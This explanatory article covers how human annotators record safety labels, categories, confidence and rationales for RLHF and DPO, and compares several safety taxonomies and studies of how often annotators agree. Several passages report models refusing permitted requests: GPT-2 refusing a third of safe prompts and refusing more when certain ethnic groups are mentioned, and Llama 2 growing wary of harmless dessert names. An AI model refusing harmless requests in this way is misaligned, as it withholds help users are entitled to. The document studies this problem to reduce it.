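# Safety category labels and rationales in human feedback for training language models

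## What an annotator records besides the preferred answer

A language model first learns by predicting the next word across a very large body of text. This makes it fluent and gives it a good deal of knowledge, but at this stage it will often ramble on from a question instead of answering it. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it on examples of good answers and then on human feedback. People compare answers that the model has written, and further training shifts the model toward the kind they prefer. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides it into three steps. Developers train a model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and then optimize the language model against the reward model's scores.

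Annotators are people paid or recruited to judge model answers. In the simplest version of the task, an annotator sees a prompt and two answers and picks the one they prefer, which yields a preference pair. Many developers also have annotators record whether an answer is unsafe and in what way, how much better the preferred answer is, how sure they are, and why they chose it. Recording all of this takes time, and the standard training formula uses only the choice.

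### From a choice to a trained model

A reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Given a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, it returns a score $r(x,y)$. Annotators supply choices and the reward model produces scores, so developers need a formula that links the two. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2:

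$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices annotators actually made become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing this loss over all pairs, with $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the other:

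$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 and the other answer 1, the gap is 1, the predicted chance of preference is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%, and the loss is $-\ln 0.73$, or 0.31. If the annotator had picked the other answer, its predicted chance would have been only 27% and the loss 1.31. When the preferred answer scores higher by 3, the probability is 95% and the loss falls to 0.05. Pairs that the reward model orders wrongly by a wide margin therefore dominate training, while those it already orders correctly by a wide margin have little effect.

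The language model then writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to raise the scores. Left alone, this tends to drift toward odd text that happens to score well. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, therefore gave each answer the reward

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

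Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to the answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same quantity for the model before reinforcement learning. $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from that earlier model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) outlines the derivation, which starts from the fact that the penalized objective has a known best solution:

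$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the two scores in the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

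$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the gap of 1 from the example above requires the preferred answer's probability, relative to the starting model, to grow by a factor about 22,000 times the rejected one's. The probability of a long answer is a product of several hundred factors, so small changes to each can produce a ratio this large. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced the method, reports results as good as or better than those of existing RLHF algorithms with almost no tuning. The annotator's work is the same under either method, since both use a prompt, two answers and a choice between them.

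### What the choice leaves out

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so adding 5 to both leaves the loss unchanged. A pair of dangerous answers, one slightly less dangerous than the other, can therefore give the same training signal as a pair of good answers. Lambert similarly notes that the chosen answer in the data is only better than the alternatives shown, and all of them may be wrong. A reward model trained on many other prompts may still score both dangerous answers low, but nothing in the loss for this pair indicates that both are dangerous.

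A preference pair doesn't record why the annotator chose one answer over the other. The annotator may have preferred that answer for its accuracy, brevity or caution, and the reward model has to learn from thousands of other pairs which property mattered. The pair also doesn't show whether the decision was close, so a slight preference and a strong one get the same label.

An invented example shows what the extra fields can hold. A user asks which household cleaning products must never be mixed. In answer A, the model declines, saying it cannot discuss dangerous chemicals. In answer B, the model lists bleach with ammonia, bleach with acids such as vinegar, and hydrogen peroxide with vinegar. It explains that these mixtures can produce substances that injure the lungs and eyes, and advises leaving the room if fumes appear. The annotator fills in the form as follows.

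| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Choice | B |
| Safety label | A: safe; B: safe |
| Safety category | Question: dangerous substances; answers: none |
| Preference strength | Much better (3 on a scale of 1 to 3) |
| Confidence rating | 4 out of 5 |
| Rationale | "The user wants to avoid an accident. B tells them what to keep apart and why. A refuses and leaves them at risk. I did not look up the peroxide warning." |

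The record needs separate fields for category and safety because the topic is hazardous but the better answer is safe. The category comes from a fixed list, called a safety taxonomy, and here it describes only the question. A developer who discarded every record filed under dangerous substances would lose the answer that keeps someone from gassing themselves in a bathroom. The safety label alone doesn't show why B is better, since the refusal is also safe and B is preferred for being more helpful.

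From the preferred and rejected answers alone, a reward model could learn to favor longer answers, compliance over refusal, or detail about toxic gases. The last two preferences would be harmful when a user asks how to produce such a gas on purpose. The rationale distinguishes the two cases by the user's aim and the use of the information to prevent harm. Whether training can use such a rationale is a separate problem.

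Commercial forms look much like this one. The large data-labeling company Scale AI has a documentation page, *RLHF*, with a sample record that includes ratings of each answer for instruction following, truthfulness, factuality and tone. For the pair, the record includes the selected answer, a number for the strength of the preference and a written justification, but no separate confidence rating. Mercor, a company that recruits expert annotators, has a template called *Example RLHF guidelines*, under which they rank answers on helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, in that order, and then explain the ranking. The explanation has to cover trade-offs, such as an answer that won on accuracy although it was somewhat more harmful. In such a case the choice alone is misleading, because the preferred answer may be the less safe of the two.

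### Strength, confidence and agreement

Preference strength is how much better one answer is than the other, and confidence is how sure the annotator is of their own judgment. In the cleaning-products record, B is much better, but the annotator holds back one point of confidence because they did not check a chemical claim. If two recipes are identical except for a spelling mistake in one, any annotator can be certain which is better, even though the difference is very small. Low confidence is a reason to doubt the label. When the preference is weak, the gap between the scores should be small, and some developers alter the loss to reflect this.

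Strength of preference and confidence are easy to mix up because the buttons for them look alike. On the typical five-point scale Lambert describes, the ends mean that one answer is far better and the middle means a tie. An eight-point scale has no middle, so the annotator has to choose. Whether an annotator reads the ends as "far better" or "quite sure" depends on the wording of the instructions. In most projects, developers reduce the scale to a binary choice before training, which removes the distinction.

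Confidence is also a self-report, and people can be sure and wrong. An outside check is to give the same item to two annotators and count how often they match. This raw agreement flatters labels that are rare. Suppose two annotators mark 100 answers as safe or unsafe. They both say safe for 80, both say unsafe for 6, and split on the other 14, seven in each direction. They agree on 86%. But each of them calls 87% of the answers safe, so two people labeling at random at those rates would agree on $0.87^2 + 0.13^2$, or 77%, by luck. Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement $p_o$ rises above this chance level $p_e$, as a share of the room available:

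$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.86-0.774}{1-0.774} \approx 0.38$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the same 86% came from a batch with equal numbers of safe and unsafe answers, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.72. Harmful answers are a small minority in most data, so high raw agreement on a safety label can hide a lot of disagreement about those few answers. When annotators choose between two answers in shuffled order, chance agreement is close to 50%, so the 73% agreement that several projects report gives a kappa of about 0.46.

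### Three early forms and what became of their fields

Leading laboratories publish little about how they use such fields today. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and frontier laboratories still treat that data as a competitive asset. However, OpenAI's papers from 2020 to 2022 describe the company's annotation forms in detail, including which fields went unused.

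In Stiennon and colleagues' September 2020 work on summaries of Reddit posts, annotators wrote down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the original post. This brought out ambiguities that a reader who knew the post might miss. They then compared two summaries on a nine-point scale, from certain that one was better to certain that the other was. The website had a space for an explanation. In a separate task, they rated summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality.

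The training loss used which answer the annotator preferred, but not how confident they were. The researchers used confidence to filter the validation set with which they picked the best reward model. For each annotator, they found the confidence level above which labels matched the researchers' own 80% of the time on average, and they kept only the labels above it. Applying the same filter to the training data made results worse. Low-confidence labels were less useful than high-confidence ones, but including them was still better than omitting them. Annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time, and taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The team still mostly collected one label per comparison because it wanted more comparisons.

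Annotators' written explanations helped researchers check a surprising result, though nobody had planned to train on them. Annotators judging summaries of news articles scored the first three sentences of the article above the human-written reference summary, 6.23 against 5.54 out of 7. The researchers suspected an error, so they looked at the 20 cases, out of 143, in which the gap was three points or more. The annotators' explanations made sense, and the problem was in the reference summaries: 13 left out a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article.

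*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) used a much more detailed form. Its model searched the web and answered questions with references. Checking such answers is laborious, and one comparison took about ten minutes. Annotators could first flag a bad question. They then read one answer, rated the trustworthiness of its sources, and marked each claim for relevance and for how well a source supported it. After doing the same for the other answer, they compared the two on unsupported information, irrelevant information, usefulness and coherence, and gave an overall verdict on a five-point scale.

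The team used only the final verdict in training. They merged "much better" with "better", which discarded how strong the preference was, and treated a tie as a 50% label for each side, so that the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal. They also tried having the reward model predict some of the other fields as a side task, but its accuracy on held-out comparisons did not improve significantly. The side task may have had patchy data, though, because the full form was compulsory in only one task in ten for most of the project, and the final reward models had about 16,000 comparisons to learn from. Nakano and colleagues still thought the idea was promising.

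Their form was also meant to make the final verdict less noisy by having the annotator go through the evidence first. In principle, extra fields can help in this way even if nobody uses the recorded answers. The published figures do not settle whether it worked. Annotators agreed with each other 73% of the time, about as often as in the summarization project, but the tasks were too different to compare.

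*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, March 2022) introduced InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT. Annotators ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. They also gave each answer a quality score from 1 to 7 and eleven yes-or-no labels, five of which concerned safety: sexual content, violent content, encouraging or failing to discourage violence or self-harm, denigrating a protected class, and harmful advice. The team trained the reward model only on the rankings and dropped ties.

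The labels were used for evaluation, and they showed that InstructGPT's answers suited a customer assistant better than GPT-3's, followed explicit constraints more often and contained fewer invented facts. The five safety labels came up too rarely on ordinary customer prompts to show any statistically significant difference between models, so a developer who wants to learn from such labels has to seek out prompts that provoke harmful answers.

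Annotators put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling the training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. They could therefore rank the same two answers to a risky request in opposite orders at the two stages while following their instructions correctly. A preference pair alone doesn't record which rule applied. A "harmful advice" label on the preferred answer would at least let someone find the cases where the rule affected the choice.

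Ouyang and colleagues first asked annotators whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because annotators had to speculate too much about how people would use the text. For example, a toxic passage does harm in a customer chatbot but may be useful to a team building a toxicity filter. They replaced the question with narrower labels, such as violent content or insults to a protected group, because annotators can check for these by reading the answer.

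## Safety taxonomies and how reliably people apply them

Ouyang and colleagues stopped asking annotators whether an answer was "potentially harmful" because the question made the annotators guess. Also in 2022, Anthropic built its Helpful and Harmless dataset, a large public collection of preference pairs, around a similar question. For the harmlessness part, crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into harmful replies and marked the more harmful of two candidate replies. Anthropic chose not to define harm, hoping that this would make the data more varied. By late 2024, developers had trained more than 200 models on the dataset.

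### An audit of undefined harm

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited the dataset and found that crowdworkers had understood "harmful" in very different ways. Some asked the model about bestiality and violent crime, while others asked about farts or what to write with alphabet soup, and one asked whether time only flows forward. All these pairs have equal weight in training because the dataset doesn't grade how harmful they are.

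The auditors then read 4,200 of the replies that crowdworkers had preferred as less harmful, about a tenth of the total. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning the model declined for a safety reason or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, by repeating the question, printing symbols or saying it did not understand. The other 43.7% were harmful, and crowdworkers had preferred them because the alternative was worse. Each conversation was read only once, so the exact shares are uncertain, but only a large error would change the finding that few of the preferred replies were acceptable.

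The Bradley-Terry formula does not represent whether a reply is harmful, acceptable or failed. A safety label on each reply would have identified the 43.7% that were harmful, but it would not have separated the acceptable replies from the failed ones, because both are safe. An annotator also has to judge helpfulness to tell those two apart.

Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small, older models on this data with DPO to see what the models would learn from it. After training on the full dataset, GPT-2 Large refused 61% of unsafe prompts, but also 34% of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. After training on the helpfulness part alone, it refused almost no prompts of either kind. The rate of mistaken refusals also depended on which group a prompt mentioned. Among safe prompts about discrimination, the model refused 92% of those that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that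 mentioned Hispanic people, compared with 30% for "young" and 20% for "older".

The likely cause is that "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness part, among slurs and talk of crime, while "old" and "young" appear more often in the helpfulness part. When the auditors removed every conversation whose prompt contained an identity term, GPT-2's refusals fell from 34% to 23% on safe prompts and from 61% to 49% on unsafe ones. One of the other two models did not improve on safe prompts. The auditors counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so the count probably includes some confused replies of the kind the data rewards. Current models are much larger and should be better at telling a group's name from the hostility around it, so these percentages do not apply to them.

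Chehbouni and colleagues argue that a leaked home address and an anti-Muslim joke are different problems that need different expertise and remedies. A dataset can support this separate treatment only if its records distinguish the two.

### Four lists of harms

Researchers at Peking University have published two of the best-known safety taxonomies. For *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) took 14 categories largely from earlier research on harmful model output. They applied them to a small model's answers to provocative prompts, many of them from Anthropic's testing data. For *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) reviewed the existing datasets with their annotators and settled on 19 categories, each with up to three severity levels.

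*Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), from the chip company Nvidia, started from the categories that moderation tools from OpenAI, Google and Meta had in common. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit association of companies and universities. An open working group there chose the benchmark's 12 hazards by consensus. The benchmark is for testing finished chatbots, while the other three lists are for labeling training data.

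| | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | AILuminate | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | 14 | 19 | 12 | 12 core, 9 finer, plus "Other" |
| What the annotator judges | Question and answer as a unit | Question and answer as a unit | Answer only | Whole dialogue |
| Several categories at once | Yes | Yes, leaving out much less serious ones | Annotator decides only whether any applies | Yes, but as few as possible |
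| Borderline option | None | None, but annotators can withdraw unclear items | Flag for review | "Needs Caution" |
| Severity levels | None | Minor, moderate, severe | None | None |
| No category of its own for | Copyright, computer crime, unqualified medical advice | Self-harm, misinformation, child abuse | Social bias, environmental damage, inaccurate medical advice | Animal abuse, environmental damage |

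Where the last row has a gap, annotators may still have flagged the harm under another category. PKU-SafeRLHF lacks the self-harm category that BeaverTails had, but its description of psychological harm mentions suicide. A developer would still have trouble finding every conversation about suicide, because those records are mixed with others about stress and anxiety.

Some of AILuminate's gaps are deliberate. It leaves out environmental impact because Ghosh and colleagues consider it untestable, and bias because a separate group is working on it. For medical, legal, financial and electoral questions, annotators check only whether an answer contains a disclaimer, not whether its advice is true. A chatbot could recommend a dangerous dose, add a line about seeing a doctor, and pass in that category. The list of categories also follows US cultural norms, and MLCommons adopted it without a public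 comment period.

To help find gaps in the categories, Nvidia's form let annotators choose "Other" for harmful texts they could not place, then pick from a list of further harms or describe the harm in their own words. The team later sorted these entries into nine more categories, including malware, fraud, manipulation and copyright. Each has few examples, but adding their names to the category list in a safety classifier's instructions raised its average F1 score on outside tests from 0.787 to 0.803. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls if a classifier misses harmful texts or flags harmless ones.) The safe and unsafe labels were the same in both runs, so the small gain came from the longer list.

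### Whether a harmful question makes the record unsafe

Suppose a user asks how to produce a toxic gas, and the model declines and offers to talk about what is going on. An annotator following AILuminate's rules would label this exchange safe, because the question serves only as context for judging the answer. It would also be safe in BeaverTails, where annotators judge whether the question and answer together are "risk-neutral", and a good answer can neutralize a dangerous question. Under Aegis 2.0's labels for whole dialogues, the exchange is unsafe.

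Nvidia labeled whole dialogues to reduce its annotators' work, but could not use those labels to judge the answers alone. For every dialogue that annotators had marked unsafe, Ghosh and colleagues had three language models judge whether the answer itself was harmful, and used the majority verdict. A classifier trained with these verdicts scored above 0.75 on one test of answers and at least 0.79 on a second. A classifier trained with the dialogue labels applied directly to the answers scored 0.51 and 0.52. Separate labels for the question and the answer would have avoided the problem but required more annotation.

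AILuminate's annotators decide only whether an answer breaks any of the rules, which saves effort. The benchmark assigns each failure to the category of the prompt, so if a prompt about defamation produces an answer that helps with fraud, the failure counts as defamation. An answer that encourages violence against an ethnic group belongs under both hate and violent crime, but the benchmark counts it once. This method has little effect on the overall grade, but it makes the grades for individual hazards less reliable.

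Borderline texts tend to end up labeled safe. Under AILuminate's guidance, annotators assume benign intent when a text is ambiguous and flag it for review only if they cannot decide. Aegis 2.0 has a "Needs Caution" label for texts without enough context, which in principle lets a bank and a gaming company treat such texts differently. But in their experiments, Ghosh and colleagues converted every "Needs Caution" label to safe, so the annotators' doubts had no effect on the classifier. They left the stricter version, which would count these texts as unsafe, for later.

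### Fine categories overlap

A developer who wants to treat tax fraud differently from burglary needs a category for each. But the finer the list, the more often two categories fit the same answer. For PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues looked for categories that do not overlap and found that they had to trade this against detail.

Economic crime and white-collar crime have a correlation of 0.55 in their data. If each category applied to 5% of answers, about 57% of the answers in one would also be in the other. This overlap is hard to avoid because economic crime covers illegal acts for "economic or professional benefits", and white-collar crime covers abuse of professional power for personal gain. Insider trading is an example of white-collar crime, while market manipulation with inside information is an example of severe economic crime. Insults overlap with discrimination in the same way,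 as do privacy violations with cybercrime. In the older BeaverTails list, hate speech and discrimination correlate at 0.408. Answers about violence in that list often also carry the label "non-violent unethical behavior", because the violence category includes helping with crimes that involve no force.

The overlap makes classification harder. Ji and colleagues trained a classifier on PKU-SafeRLHF that tells safe from unsafe with 93% accuracy but gets the exact set of categories right in only 71.3% of cases. An exact match is a demanding standard, since a classifier with 98.2% accuracy on each of the 19 categories would achieve it in only about 71% of cases if its errors were independent. However, high accuracy on a rare category doesn't show that a classifier can detect it, because one that never predicted animal abuse would be right about that category nearly every time.

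Nvidia's Aegis 2.0 classifier reaches up to 94% on categories, but under a much looser rule, which groups related categories into broad themes and counts any prediction within the right theme as correct. For example, a prediction of profanity can count as correct when the right label is hate speech. Because the scoring rules differ, the two results cannot show which list is easier to apply.

How a list divides up harm also affects comparisons between tools. On PKU-SafeRLHF's test data, OpenAI's moderation tool caught only 5% of the unsafe answers, although 96% of the answers it flagged were unsafe. The tool covered five major categories of harm, compared with 19 in the test, so much of the crime in the test probably fell outside its list. Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta with a broader list, was 88% accurate. The Peking University classifier had an advantage because its training labels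 followed the same definitions as the test.

### What counts as severe

The categories do not distinguish a stolen sandwich from a looted pension fund. PKU-SafeRLHF adds severity levels for this purpose, and defines them by who is affected and what kind of help they would need:

- Minor harm causes slight discomfort or has a limited social effect. It does not break the law, and people can deal with it themselves.
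- Moderate harm can seriously injure or kill individuals and may be illegal. It calls for the police, doctors or other professionals.
- Severe harm affects whole groups, with mass casualties or large economic losses, and calls for a national or international response.

An answer that could get one person killed is therefore rated moderate. This makes more sense for ranking disasters than for rating a chatbot that mostly talks to one person at a time. Some categories do not use the whole scale. Copyright has no severe level, and human trafficking has no minor one.

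The severity levels also depend more on the event discussed than on how much the answer helps someone carry it out. In one of the dataset's published examples, a user asks how to break into a government database, and both answers offer general remarks about deceptive emails and software flaws. Both are rated severe because stealing state secrets is severe, though someone who knew the field might think neither answer would help an attacker much. Annotators still had to say which was less harmful, and they chose the shorter one.

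Ji and colleagues report 85% accuracy for their severity classifier, but it correctly labeled only 47% of minor harms, compared with 85% of moderate harms and 64% of severe ones. A company that used it to warn users about minor harms and block more serious ones would mishandle about half of the minor harms.

### How often annotators agree

In the larger release of BeaverTails, each question-answer pair got 3.34 annotations on average. Annotators agreed on the safety label 81.68% of the time. About 55% of the labels are "unsafe", so chance agreement is roughly 51% and kappa is about 0.63. Annotators agreed much less when they compared two answers. They agreed on which was less harmful 60.91% of the time and on which was more helpful 62.39% of the time, with kappas of only about 0.22 and 0.25.

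People seem to label an answer as unsafe more reliably than they judge which of two answers is less harmful. Part of the difference comes from the pairs being compared. Ji and colleagues required every safe answer to rank above every unsafe one, so most of the disagreement presumably concerns pairs in which both answers are safe or both are unsafe. The answers in those pairs differ less, and the categories do not help people rank them.

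Nvidia reports about 74% agreement for Aegis 2.0, not corrected for chance. In PKU-SafeRLHF, annotators matched the project's researchers 83.8% of the time and its quality-control team 85.1% of the time. These two figures are hard to interpret because annotators saw GPT-4's suggested labels and analysis before they decided, and the quality-control process also used GPT-4. The quality-control team also sent back batches that failed inspection, and the guidelines let annotators set aside highly subjective questions. These practices probably make the data cleaner, but they also raise agreement, so the figures don't show that people would reach the same verdict alone.

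Language models, like people, disagree when they label answers for safety. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) had five models label BeaverTails answers about drugs and weapons. Every pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the answers, even when both came from the same family.

### DICES: a hundred opinions on each conversation

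With three annotators per item, it is hard to tell whether disagreement reflects divided public opinion or one careless annotator. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected far more ratings per item. They had 123 raters in the United States each judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. They aimed to recruit equal numbers of raters across combinations of age group and ethnicity. A second set has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from raters in the United States and India.

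Raters answered 16 safety questions about each of the 350 conversations, under five headings: harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and policy violations. They could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure", and a single "yes" made their overall verdict unsafe. The team removed 19 raters who had worked suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 gave 36,400 verdicts, of which just over 60% were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

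Safety experts had also labeled each conversation, and their verdict differed from the crowd's majority in 34% of cases. In 30% the expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and in 4% the reverse. The crowd was more lenient even though one "yes" among 16 questions was enough for an unsafe verdict. Majority voting explains some of this, because if 40 of 104 raters see a serious problem, the majority label is still safe.

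Agreement within ethnic groups also varied, but the ranking depended on the measure. Latino raters had the highest inter-rater reliability, while White raters had the largest share giving the most popular answer and multiracial raters had the smallest. The two measures can rank groups differently when one group calls a larger share of conversations safe, for the same reason that raw agreement and kappa can diverge. Each group had only 13 to 25 raters, so these results are not enough to establish that one group agrees more than another.

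A similar exercise with generated images found even less consensus. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) introduces DIVE, a set of 1,000 prompts with images and 31,980 ratings from people in 30 combinations of gender, ethnicity and age. The paper reports an inter-rater reliability of 0.24, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Raters also gave lower scores when asked how harmful an image was to themselves than when asked how harmful it was to others.

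### Mistakes, unclear rules and different values

Aroyo and colleagues could not say how much of the disagreement in DICES was sincere and how much came from error or bad task design. Asking annotators to explain their labels is expensive, and people are often wrong about their own reasons, so Oesterling and colleagues tried to work out each annotator's rules from the labels alone. They described each DICES conversation with a list of features, such as "user: asks for advice" or "model: changing the subject". For each annotator, they fitted short rules of the form "unsafe if this feature and that one are both present", and compared them with rules fitted to the expert labels.

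When the method was first tested on language models, its rules reproduced between 71% and 83% of the models' own labels. In another test, the team told one model to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the fitted rules recovered the difference.

Applying the method to people showed that some annotators had misunderstood the task. They marked a conversation unsafe whenever the user said something harmful, even if the chatbot responded well, when they were supposed to judge only the chatbot's last reply. The mistake may not be their fault, since Aroyo and colleagues describe most of the questions as asking what "the conversation" contains. The same confusion between question and answer spoiled Nvidia's dialogue labels.

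Some annotators also objected when the chatbot changed the subject without rejecting a harmful remark, and others objected when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts called such replies safe, but the policy had no rule that settled either case.

Oesterling and colleagues also compared ratings across age and education groups. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the chatbot talked kindly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this response unsafe, and older raters were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. Raters with a college degree judged this unsafe as medical advice, while those with a high school education or less judged it safe.

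These examples are suggestive, but a rule can predict someone's labels without explaining their motive. The rater who objects to a change of subject may have misread the instructions, or may firmly believe that a chatbot should contradict a racist. The researchers acknowledge that clarifying a rule often means choosing between values, and they do not claim that age or education causes the differences. They also describe the data as coming from 123 raters, the number before Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 for poor work. If those 19 were still included, some of the rules may reflect careless rating.

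The cause of a disagreement matters because most projects settle disagreements by majority vote, which reliably corrects only careless mistakes. If each annotator is right 85% of the time and their mistakes are independent, three votes give the right label 94% of the time and five give it 97%. Voting is needed for long checklists because an annotator who wrongly answers "yes" to 2% of questions will call 28% of safe conversations unsafe on a 16-question checklist. Voting fails when many annotators make the same mistake, as they will if the form misleads them.

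When a rule is unclear, a majority vote hides annotators' disagreement about what it means. Suppose 60% of annotators think that changing the subject is unsafe and 40% think it is fine. A panel of three will vote unsafe about 65% of the time, so similar conversations will get opposite labels depending on who labels them. A panel of 101 would vote unsafe almost every time, but the labels would be consistent only because the more popular reading had become the rule without anyone deciding that it should. Rewriting the instructions to settle the question would cost less than hiring that many annotators.

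When annotators disagree because their values differ, a larger panel makes the minority's view less likely to decide the label. If only a fifth of annotators, all from one group, find a certain joke degrading, a panel of three will mark it unsafe by majority vote about 10% of the time. With five annotators this falls to 6%, and with a large panel it is close to zero. For most of the demographic groups in DICES, Oesterling and colleagues found conversations that the group's majority called unsafe and the overall majority called safe. They suggest adding each group's own rules to those of the majority, so that an objection from any group counts. But the added rules can only move a text's label toward unsafe, so the more groups a developer includes, the more a model would refuse. The Helpful and Harmless audit suggests that a model may end up refusing the people its refusals are meant to protect.

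Several studies from 2026 tested whether trained professionals with detailed criteria agree on safety ratings in mental health, where the categories in general lists are crude. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) had three clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations on five dimensions. The most common conflict, at 27.5% of 229 disagreements, was between "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm". These are not neighboring grades, which suggests that the clinicians did not disagree mainly about degree.

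Practicing together improves agreement among raters, but only to a limited extent. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a study of chatbots' conversations with adolescents, three clinicians' ratings became more similar over two rounds of calibration, but agreement among all three reached an alpha of only 0.55 (alpha is similar to kappa but allows for more than two raters). The researchers attribute the remaining disagreement to differences in the clinicians' values, priorities and training. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) also found no reliable consensus among board-certified psychiatrists, and attributes their disagreement to different professional frameworks rather than demographics.

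A majority label from three such clinicians depends heavily on which three the developer hired. Keeping each clinician's vote requires no extra labeling and lets the developer see which labels another panel might reverse. Someone still has to decide how the chatbot should answer a suicidal teenager, since counting votes can't settle that.

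## Training on safety labels

Once a developer has settled on a safety label for each answer, they can use the labels to choose prompts and pairs for the dataset, add a term to the reward model's loss, or help train a second model that scores only harm. Most of these methods use only the "safe" or "unsafe" label, even when annotators have also chosen from 14 or 19 categories.

### Choosing the data

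Developers often use categories before training to decide which prompts to include. For PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues wrote guidelines and sample prompts for each category, then had language models generate more prompts for one category at a time, at three levels of severity. As a result, the data includes harms such as animal abuse, which would rarely appear in a sample of ordinary conversations.

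Counting examples by category also shows which categories have few examples. *OOD-MMSafe* (2026), which deals with models that read images as well as text, lists 6,583 training examples in six categories, 565 of them on self-harm. Classifiers can be less accurate on categories with few examples. *SHARD* (2026) describes a classifier that sorts prompts into five categories. Its F1 score was 0.945 for "harm and misuse" but 0.857 for "privacy and property", probably because it had fewer examples of the latter.

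Labels on the answers show which prompts a model still handles badly. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained a model in three rounds, each with a different mix of ordinary prompts, risky prompts that the model already answered safely, and risky prompts that it still answered unsafely. By the second round the model answered most of the risky prompts safely, so researchers attacked it by hand to find new ones.

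The share of safety data matters too. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of chat models that Meta released openly. The researchers kept the helpfulness data at about 900,000 examples and increased the safety data in steps from none to about 100,000. According to Meta's own reward models, safety scores improved greatly and the average helpfulness score stayed flat.

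Needless refusals rose even though the average stayed flat. They remained very rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05% with all the safety data, but were much more common on 210 harmless prompts Meta had designed to look dangerous. One was a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. With more safety data, the model also became more cautious about a dessert called "sex in a pan".

### Dropping or reversing pairs

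Llama 2's annotators wrote prompts and chose between two answers to each, with separate tasks for helpfulness and safety. In the safety task, they wrote prompts meant to elicit unsafe answers, chose the safer answer, and recorded whether each was safe. Both answers were safe in 47% of the pairs and both were unsafe in 35%. In the other 18%, only the preferred answer was safe.

Touvron and colleagues excluded every pair in which the preferred answer was unsafe and the other was safe, because they believed people would also prefer the safer answer. The published shares leave these pairs out, so they don't show how often annotators made this choice. Annotators were asked to pick the safest answer, so preferring an unsafe answer to a safe one contradicts their own labels and is probably a mistake.

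The 35% of pairs with two unsafe answers stayed in. They teach a reward model which of two harmful answers is worse, but DPO would use them to make one harmful answer more likely relative to the other. SafeDPO, a variant of DPO that uses safety labels, therefore drops them. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, set out its rules, which differ from Llama 2's in three of the four possible cases:

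| Preferred answer | Other answer | Llama 2 | SafeDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Keep | Keep |
| Safe | Unsafe | Keep | Keep, and require a larger gap |
| Unsafe | Safe | Drop | Reverse, and require a larger gap |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Keep | Drop |

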